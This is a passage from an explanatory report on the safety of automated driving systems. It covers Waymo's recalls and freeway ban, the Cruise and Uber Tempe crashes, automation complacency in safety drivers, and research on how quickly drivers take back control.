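These groups are still broad. Koopman and Widen also list children, road workers, people with limited mobility and people with darker skin among those an ADS might endanger. Waymo's seven crashes with injured pedestrians are too few to divide by age or disability, so a fault that affected only wheelchair users could easily go unnoticed. Companies can look for such faults in simulation and on test tracks without waiting for more crash data.

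Risk can also shift between neighborhoods. Of the San Francisco Fire Department's 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That share may be high because the district is one of the busiest in the city for emergency calls. A fair comparison would divide the incidents by the number of calls and robotaxi trips in each area. Even if the Tenderloin has more incidents only because it has more emergencies, its residents still face more of the delays in emergency response, and the obvious remedy is to route robotaxis around active emergency scenes there.

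A designer can deliberately transfer risk from some people to others, for instance by programming a car to swerve into one pedestrian to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car likely to hurt someone should be allowed to brake or steer to reduce the harm, but not to steer into anyone who was not already in danger. This rule might sometimes lead to more deaths overall, but they expect such dilemmas to account for only a small fraction of crashes, so the rule would have little effect on average safety.

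### Careless driving in a particular case

The law doesn't let a driver offset one careless act with years of good driving. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They argue that if an automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer should be held responsible as a human driver would be, even if its fleet has halved the death rate.

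The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco is a harder case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her before stopping. According to Koopman and Widen, it then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

The human driver caused the initial collision, and even an attentive person might not have avoided the second. But a person who had just hit someone would normally get out and find her before moving the car. Pulling over, often a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, injured her further. A crash count would record one injury crash, started by the first driver, and would not separate the harm that may have been unavoidable from the harm that any competent driver would have prevented.

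Cruise suspended its operations after the crash, and General Motors later gave up the business. The crash set one company back, as Kalra had feared, though Cruise's incomplete reporting to NHTSA also damaged trust. The industry continued, and Waymo later expanded to many more cities.

A company can also make a poor safety record look good by blaming other drivers. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car because it expected that car to turn off the road. When the car continued straight, the robotaxi stopped in its path and they collided. The company could blame the speeding driver, but a more cautious robotaxi would have waited for the car to pass.

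They therefore propose that an ADS should have fewer crashes than human drivers, both in total and counting only those that are its own fault. Waymo does well on both comparisons, since its total injury crashes and its liability claims are each far below the human benchmark.

A careless act is relevant to compensation whatever the average crash rate is. Whether it should affect the company's permission to operate depends on what it shows about future driving. One human driver's lapse is little evidence about other drivers, but Cruise's other cars could have made the same mistake.

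### One driver in thousands of cars

Cars running the same software release share its faults, so thousands of them can start making the same new mistake overnight, which doesn't happen with human drivers. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, for example, every car that reaches that lane in similar conditions may drive into it.

Two fleets can have the same average crash rate and very different risks. Suppose that one fleet averages one crash a day, and the crashes are independent. The chance of ten or more on a given day is about one in nine million. A second fleet has a perfect record for 999 days, and then a storm triggers a shared fault that causes 1,000 crashes in one day. It also averages one crash a day, but those 1,000 crashes could overwhelm the city's hospitals and ambulances.

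Because the cars share software, a company can also correct thousands of them with one update, which is not possible with human drivers. In the United States, a recall may consist only of such an update.

Waymo's recalls show both effects. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that the company recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 over a software defect that had led to minor crashes with obstacles in the road. The obstacles included gates and chains, which people see easily but which can be hard for sensors to detect or classify.

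On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo applied a temporary remedy to all of them that same day by narrowing the conditions in which they could drive. The remedy was incomplete, and in May floodwater in Atlanta stopped several more of its cars.

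### The freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows how hard a shared fault can be to correct:

- **May 18, 2026:** Seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service that week.
- **June:** The company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Its report to regulators described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, as Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, recounts.
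- **July:** Waymo updated the software and began to return its cars to freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.
- **November 5:** Three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, gives both dates.
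- **November 11:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides everywhere else too.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in the construction zones. Waymo responded that the November incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The company continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

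Waymo's average crash rate can't settle this dispute, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Waymo has also said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but if most of those zones are on city streets, the figure is little help in judging freeway driving. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but nobody has published a human rate to compare with Waymo's.

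The DMV still had good reason to act before anyone got hurt. The cars had repeated the error after the company believed it was fixed, several had made it on the same day, and road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

The harm from a shared fault depends on how often it causes a crash per mile, how many miles the fleet drives each day, and how many days pass until the fault is fixed. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 550,000 miles a day. At that pace, a fault that caused one crash per million miles would cause about one crash if it were fixed in two days, and about 100 if it were fixed in six months. A fleet ten times as large would reach 100 crashes in under three weeks. As a fleet grows, its operator has to find and correct faults faster to keep their total harm from rising.

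### What compliance with standards adds

Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards before they deploy an ADS. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed computer. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design or sensors can't handle a situation. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. The standards let companies choose their technology but require them to look for hazards, including faults that could affect many cars at once, and to reduce the risks. American law doesn't require carmakers to follow these standards.

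Compliance with American federal safety standards gives much weaker evidence about driving, because those standards test particular equipment, such as rear-view cameras and tire pressure warnings. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that an automated vehicle could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

Industry standards can't replace a crash count either. Carmakers usually follow ISO 26262 by reducing the risk from one hazard at a time, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks that remain. Together, many small risks could still make a car more dangerous than a human driver. Following a standard is most useful before a company has driven enough miles to measure its crash rate, and for catching rare faults that those miles may not reveal.

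### How much safer does the public want the cars to be?

Liu and colleagues (2018), cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the vehicles would need to be about 100 times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less risk, and Kalra and Groves thought that waiting for a 75% reduction would do too much harm.

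Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark for injury crashes and about 19 times as safe for serious-injury crashes. They are only 3.2 times as safe by the IIHS researchers' count of crashes that a person would report to the police, and all three figures are far below 100.

Calling a system safe involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and defines unreasonable risk partly by "valid societal moral concepts". Public preference is relevant to that judgment, though it doesn't change how many people a system injures, and people who reject a system in a survey may feel differently after a few rides. The wishes of pedestrians carry particular weight because, unlike passengers, they have no say in whether they encounter a robotaxi.

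There is also a statistical reason to ask for a large margin. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company's cars could therefore appear several times as safe as human drivers without driving any better, if the company compared them with people driving on a more dangerous mix of roads. A fourfold or fivefold advantage is harder to attribute to that mismatch alone. Such a large margin is less necessary if researchers carefully match the roads, places and vehicles.

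### When extra criteria are worth a delay

Supporters of early deployment reply that every additional criterion can keep a beneficial system off the road. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars have about 310 fewer injury crashes every six months than average human drivers would have over the same distance. Withdrawing the whole fleet for half a year because of a freeway fault could therefore cause hundreds of injury crashes, depending on how passengers traveled instead.

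California's order avoided most of that loss because it applied only to freeways, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Restricting a system only in the conditions where a fault occurs can protect the people at risk while preserving most of the benefit.

The extra criteria shouldn't all affect deployment equally. If evidence shows that an ADS increases one group's risk, regulators should restrict where or how it drives and require a correction. If a company can't quickly correct a fault shared across its cars, regulators should limit the size of its fleet. A single careless act should affect deployment only if other cars could repeat it. Public disapproval alone is a poor reason to keep out a system that reduces injuries for every group, though regulators should consider the chance of a backlash when they decide how fast to let the system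 expand.

Companies can reduce the danger of shared faults by releasing software in stages. If Waymo first gave an update to 100 cars for a week, they would drive about 96,000 miles before the rest of the fleet received it. That would probably expose a fault that occurred once every 10,000 miles, but probably not one that occurred once every million. Guarding against rarer faults would require simulation, a longer trial or a quick way to stop the fleet.

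The harm from delay is also much less certain when a company has not yet shown a safety benefit. Holding back a new ADS with few driverless miles may prevent crashes, or it may lead to more crashes by human drivers. Regulators should then give heavy weight to evidence from standards, simulation and a small pilot fleet, because they have no reliable crash rate to weigh against it.

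## How well do people watch a system that rarely fails?

A company with too few driverless miles to measure a crash rate usually puts an employee in the car to catch the system's errors before they cause a crash. But psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at spotting rare events over long periods.

When an automated system seldom fails, the person watching it has few failures to detect and detects them less reliably as time passes. As they see the system work, they trust it more and check it less often. Because they rarely drive or look at the road, they also get out of practice at driving and know less about the traffic around the car when the system fails.

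### Why people miss rare failures

In the Second World War, British radar operators looking for submarines missed more of them the longer they stayed on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer took a double step and they had to press a key.

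Volunteers who watched without a break missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. After that their performance changed little, and they missed 28% in the last half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show it.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied people who, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, had a machine to rely on. The participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch the faults it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

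The participants with the steady system had learned what to expect and turned their attention to the other tasks. Checking an automated system less because it has usually worked is called automation complacency. Without the other tasks, people caught nearly all the faults, so complacency depends partly on having something else to do.

Some of this behavior is reasonable. Suppose a car's movement looks wrong to its supervisor in 95% of failures but also in 1% of moments when nothing is wrong. If one moment in ten is a failure, 91% of the movements that look wrong are real failures. If one moment in 100,000 is a failure, only about 0.1% are. At that rate, a supervisor who waits to see whether the car will correct itself is nearly always right, but waiting may leave no time to prevent a crash.

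Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, explained how this affects the supervisor's job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and drew on existing research, not an experiment of her own. She observed that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the person whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part.

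Bainbridge also pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators who only monitor also know less about the current state of the process, because that knowledge comes largely from controlling it. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has to suddenly take over has no time for this kind of preparation.

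Relying on automation probably erodes some skills more than others. In a 2014 simulator study of airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that the pilots could still fly well by hand after years of relying on automation, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what had failed. Drivers may likewise have less trouble steering than understanding the situation.

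### When a better system needs a better supervisor

A more reliable system gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to look, so the supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a driver who is unlikely to be ready to brake at a stop sign after the car has stopped correctly at the previous 999.

Improving a system doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, because the number of uncaught failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. The table uses invented figures.

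| System | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share missed by supervisor | Failures caught | Failures not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 10 | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Improved version | 2 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mature version | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The improved version fails a fifth as often as the prototype, yet 20% more failures per hour get past its supervisor. The mature version is much safer than either, but its supervisor adds little to that safety, catching only one failure in 100,000 hours. The risk is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people pay less attention but still fails fairly often. A large enough improvement always outweighs the loss of attention, because a supervisor can at worst miss every failure. In this example, any system that fails less than once in 1,000 hours is safer than the supervised prototype, even with nobody watching.

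At Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a full-time safety driver who covered 50,000 miles a year would see one about every 16 years, and many of those would be another driver's fault. Errors that call for an intervention are more common than crashes, but they still occur less often than the signals Mackworth's volunteers had to detect, which came every two and a half minutes on average.

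### Google's employees on the highway

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who were not on the project. The employees drove to the freeway manually, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the system was an early prototype and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew that a camera was recording them.

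Google wrote in its October 2015 report on the project that people trusted the system very quickly once they saw that it worked. One man turned around to look for his laptop in the back seat while the car was traveling at 65 mph. In 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that recordings from the trial also showed people putting on makeup and one person asleep. The company decided instead to build a car that would never need to hand control back to the driver.

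Google's trial influenced the whole industry, but it is weak evidence of how common inattention is. Google didn't publish how many drivers stopped paying attention, and it had no comparison group of people driving ordinary cars, who also put on makeup and reach into the back seat. Google also had a commercial interest in the conclusion because it was developing cars with no driver. The trial does show that some volunteers stopped watching despite a signed promise and a visible camera.

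### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A natural remedy is to make sure people keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this remedy in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Most of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analyzed the reactions of 76 of those drivers in detail.

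The 76 drivers sat in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while an employee in the back seat controlled it. The researchers explained the system's limitations, gave examples such as objects in the lane, and told the drivers to intervene whenever necessary. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received reminders, which became more insistent if ignored. The researchers also told 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

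The Volvo followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) without trouble. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. The Volvo was about three seconds from the object, and it neither braked nor gave a warning. The drivers could briefly see the object earlier, from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before they reached it.

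Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%). The reminders had worked in the sense that all but one of the 76 were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. Keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference either:

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Told to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Not told to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
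| High trust in the car to handle the event | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

About a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never began to steer. When the researchers asked them afterward, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told it might not. Victor and colleagues concluded that a supervisor has to understand that action is needed, not just look at the threat.

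Attention earlier in the drive still mattered. An earlier analysis of the same drivers, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, found that 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the object just before the crash, but they may not have been following the drive closely enough to notice that the car was not responding to it.

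The result for trust is less certain than it looks because drivers rated their trust after the event, and having just crashed or avoided a crash may have affected their answers. The test also took place on an empty track with a soft obstacle and a researcher in the back seat, which may have made drivers feel safer than they would on a highway.

None of the 76 met the obstacle while driving an ordinary car, so the experiment can't show how many would have hit it anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator, using the same kinds of hazard for both. Drivers supervising a hands-off level 2 system began to respond significantly later than drivers in manual control, and were closer in time to a collision when they did. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed.

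Both studies compare supervised automation with ordinary driving or with a perfect supervisor, not with unsupervised automation. In the Volvo experiment, the car would have hit the object every time if nobody had been supervising it. The drivers fell well short of perfect supervision, but they prevented 55 of 76 crashes.

### Do level 2 systems reduce crashes?

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), examined insurance claims and police-reported crashes for Nissan and BMW models. Automatic emergency braking was associated with fewer crashes, but they found no convincing evidence that adding level 2 automation reduced crashes further. A further reduction would be expected if the automation and an attentive driver worked well together. David Harkey, who heads both organizations, said partial automation was a convenience feature like power windows or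 heated seats, not a safety feature.

The two technologies rely on the driver in opposite ways. With automatic emergency braking, a person drives and the machine intervenes when the person makes a mistake. The machine monitors the road just as well however rarely it has to act. With Level 2 automation, the machine does the continuous work and the person has to step in during rare emergencies.

The lack of a measurable benefit is not evidence that level 2 systems cause harm, because drivers use them for only part of their mileage, mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are already rare. A modest benefit or a modest increase in risk during those miles could be too small to detect in crash rates across all miles. Cars with the system may also have better headlights or different owners, which could affect their crash rates.

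In April 2024, NHTSA finished a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, was allegedly in use. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. An attentive driver could have responded to most of those hazards. But the review covered only crashes, so it leaves out every case in which a driver noticed the hazard and braked in time, and it can't show what share of Autopilot's errors drivers catch.

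None of these studies can show whether a level 4 car is safer without a person supervising it, because they cover level 2 cars, which are not designed to drive without a person.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a paid supervisor occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and a video of the operator's face. The table combines these two records from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

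| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
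| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took over | Began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

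The ADS had more than five seconds of warning but could not determine that the pedestrian was walking across the road, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had been looking toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the 39 minutes the car was on public roads. While the car was moving, she looked down there 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

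The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That description fits only partly, because she set up the phone before the drive began rather than simply letting her attention drift. But complacency helps explain why the choice could seem harmless. She had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's fleet had done so about 50,000 times. She was not tired, as far as investigators could tell, and she had a clean disciplinary record and a recent performance award.

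### What Uber had removed

Uber relied on the operator more heavily as it took other protections away:

- **The second operator.** Uber had used two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, it gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two.
- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched this off while its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car could not choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
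- **Hard braking by the ADS.** Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It therefore made the ADS wait for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the ADS would not use that braking even to soften the impact.
- **Checks on the operators.** Uber had cameras pointing at them but seldom looked at the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

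Uber should have known from the 18 cases that it could not count on its operators to watch the road. The NTSB had warned of the same weakness in its 2017 report on a crash in Williston, Florida, where the driver of a level 2 car relied too heavily on the automation.

With the same software and an empty seat, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about the same speed, so the operator's presence did not directly make the crash worse. But Uber's engineers had designed the car's emergency response around her, and a driver who can't be trusted to look up is more dangerous in a car that relies on the operator to brake. Still, nobody should have allowed a system this immature on a public road without an operator.

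Uber's records also include a case in which an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had crossed into the car's lane, then steered into a parked car. This may still have been better than a head-on crash.

### Cameras and alerts

Supporters of supervision argue that companies can manage drivers' attention instead of just demanding it. Older systems checked for slight turns of the steering wheel, which drivers could fake with a weight. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. When the driver looks away for too long, the car typically shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and eventually slows down or locks the driver out of the system.

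In the Volvo experiments, such alerts kept people's eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite more encouraging results from Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), who made drivers put their hands on the wheel if they had ignored reminders to look ahead. Those drivers responded better when the car began to drift out of its lane without warning. Hands on the wheel may help with a sudden steering error, which the driver can feel, even if they don't help with a stationary object.

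Drivers also adapt to alerts. In a 2024 study, IIHS followed 14 people who used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. In about half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register.

Over the weeks, the drivers responded faster to the first warning, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also learned how long they could look away or use their hands for something else before the next warning. The researchers considered escalating reminders very effective at changing drivers' behavior, but doubted that the drivers had become more attentive. A company that judged its alerts by how rarely they escalated would have missed that drivers were learning to time their distractions.

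Steering sensors can also cause unintended takeovers. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which Tesla drivers said they sometimes switched the automation off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. Others said they were locked out of the automation after a phone call or music distracted them. A lockout protects the public from an inattentive supervisor, but that same person then has to drive unless the car can stop safely by itself.

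Camera systems avoid the accidental steering, but sunglasses can hide the eyes, and some drivers hold a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be looking ahead. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 level 2 systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Even a perfect camera only measures where a person is looking, so it would not have flagged the drivers who crashed in Sweden, who were looking in the right place.

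### Shorter shifts and second observers

An employer can do more than a carmaker to keep drivers attentive. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The passenger took over recording events, so the driver no longer had to look at the tablet.

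The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem, but Uber published no measurements of how much better its crews detected errors. By then, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with better software and Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so a fall in crashes would not have shown which change was responsible.

Mackworth's results support breaks, but his volunteers got worse within the first hour, which suggests that two hours is a long time to watch without one. City driving offers more to look at than a blank dial, which may slow the decline. Shorter shifts would have made no difference in Tempe, because the operator had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes.

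A second observer helps most if the two people miss different failures. If each independently misses 30% of failures, 9% are missed by both. But they are watching the same reliable car and may relax together. Suppose each independently misses 50% of failures during quiet periods and 10% at other times, and half of all failures happen during quiet periods. Each still misses 30% overall, but 13% are now missed by both. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey warned in a 2010 review that teams, like individuals, can rely too much on automated advice. An observer in the passenger seat also has to warn the driver, which leaves less time to respond.

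The simplest benefit of a second person may be that it is much harder to watch a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

### Paid observers and car owners

The limits of attention apply to both groups. Mackworth's volunteers had only one task and no reason to think a machine would do it for them, but they still got worse at detecting signals. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Pay, training and a professional title are therefore not enough to make a safety driver reliable.

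Safety drivers should be less complacent when monitoring is their only task, since complacency disappeared under that condition in Parasuraman's experiment. Car owners buy automation partly to relax or do something else. Uber gave its operator a second task, the tablet, and failed to stop her from adding a third.

The findings on how drivers get around alerts come from people using private cars. An employer, unlike a carmaker, can review recordings, remove a phone from the car, or take a driver off the road after one violation. The insurance results for level 2 cars also apply only to owners, who choose when to switch the system on. Google's employees were somewhere between private owners and professional test drivers, because they worked for the company but were using the cars to commute.

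It is less clear whether the Volvo experiment applies to safety drivers. Its participants had at most a classroom session of training, and they had never seen the car fail. A safety driver in an early prototype sees it fail regularly, which should correct the belief that it will always act. As the software improves, employers could preserve that experience by staging failures on a test track, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to keep baggage screeners alert. Bainbridge similarly wrote in 1983 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

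## How quickly and how well do people take back control?

A supervisor who notices a problem must then take control in time and drive well enough to avoid a crash. Researchers usually measure the speed of the response as takeover time, which is the time from the car's request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers in experiments take about three seconds on average, but they often start to steer or brake before they know what is around them.

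### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps, some of which overlap:

1. The driver notices the request, which may be a sound, a symbol or a vibration.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver's hands and feet reach the wheel and pedals.
4. The driver works out what is ahead, what is alongside and how fast the car is going.
5. The driver chooses whether to brake, steer or simply drive on.
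6. The driver carries out that choice and steadies the car.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several of these steps in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (2017). They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator of a German freeway. One group drove manually, one watched the automation drive at 120 km/h (75 mph), one read articles on a tablet, and one played Tetris on a tablet. The table shows how long it took 90% of the most distracted drivers to reach each step.

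| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

These figures suggest that some drivers had control of the car for several seconds before they checked a mirror. The gap for any one driver is uncertain, because the drivers who were slowest to switch off the automation may not have been the slowest to check a mirror. Drivers can also look without understanding what they see, like the Volvo drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and hit it.

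Drivers can get their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic, because reaching for the wheel is a practiced movement that requires no knowledge of the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time drivers needed to get ready at the controls hardly changed from one situation to another. To understand the traffic, drivers have to look in several places in turn, which takes longer on a busy road. The automation may switch off before they have finished. In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, a touch on the brake pedal was enough to switch it off.

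A takeover also continues well after the driver first touches the controls, so a takeover time of three seconds leaves out much of it. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the first input until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. The 38 drivers took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. The longer time doesn't necessarily mean worse driving, since a careful driver may slow down and wait to see where a pedestrian goes.

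### Five seconds of warning, or seven

How well people drive during those later steps depends partly on how much warning they get. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested two warning times on 32 BMW employees in a simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while the participants did an absorbing task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they didn't need to watch the road unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The request to take over sounded at that moment, five or seven seconds before the participant's car would reach the crash. Another 17 employees drove the same road manually without a warning.

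The drivers who had five seconds to take over began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average and to steer after 2.3. For those who had seven seconds, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. The drivers with more time used some of the extra time to decide, and still had more left for the maneuver.

Both groups drove much more roughly than the manual drivers. With five seconds, their strongest acceleration in any direction, including braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 meters per second squared, close to that of a full emergency stop. Manual drivers in the same situation averaged 2.9. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Three of the drivers with five seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

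Most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. This did no harm because Gold and colleagues had kept the middle lane empty, but they judged that the risk of a collision would have been high if another car had been in the blind spot.

The manual comparison groups contained only five and eight usable participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference also may not apply to gentler handovers. Kuehn and colleagues found that when a hazard appeared just after the takeover, distracted drivers braked no later than manual drivers. They also kept similar distances from the car ahead and drove a little more slowly. Collisions and other critical situations were about as common as in manual driving.

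The design of the automation probably explains much of this contrast. Kuehn and colleagues' simulated car stayed in its lane and kept its distance after the takeover request, and would brake to a stop for an obstacle. Gold and colleagues' drivers had to avoid the crash themselves within a few seconds. Distracted people can apparently take over reasonably well if the car keeps driving safely until they are ready.

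### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what makes people faster or slower.

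| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Request instead of no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

Having to put something down delays drivers much more than looking at something else does. A carmaker could save part of that second by showing films on the car's own screen, which it can blank when the car issues a takeover request. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

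Drivers take over more slowly when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take control when there was no hazard, as a car might ask a driver to do before leaving a freeway. The participants either watched the automation or read a newspaper at a simulated 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Take-over times were longer and varied more when participants were reading.

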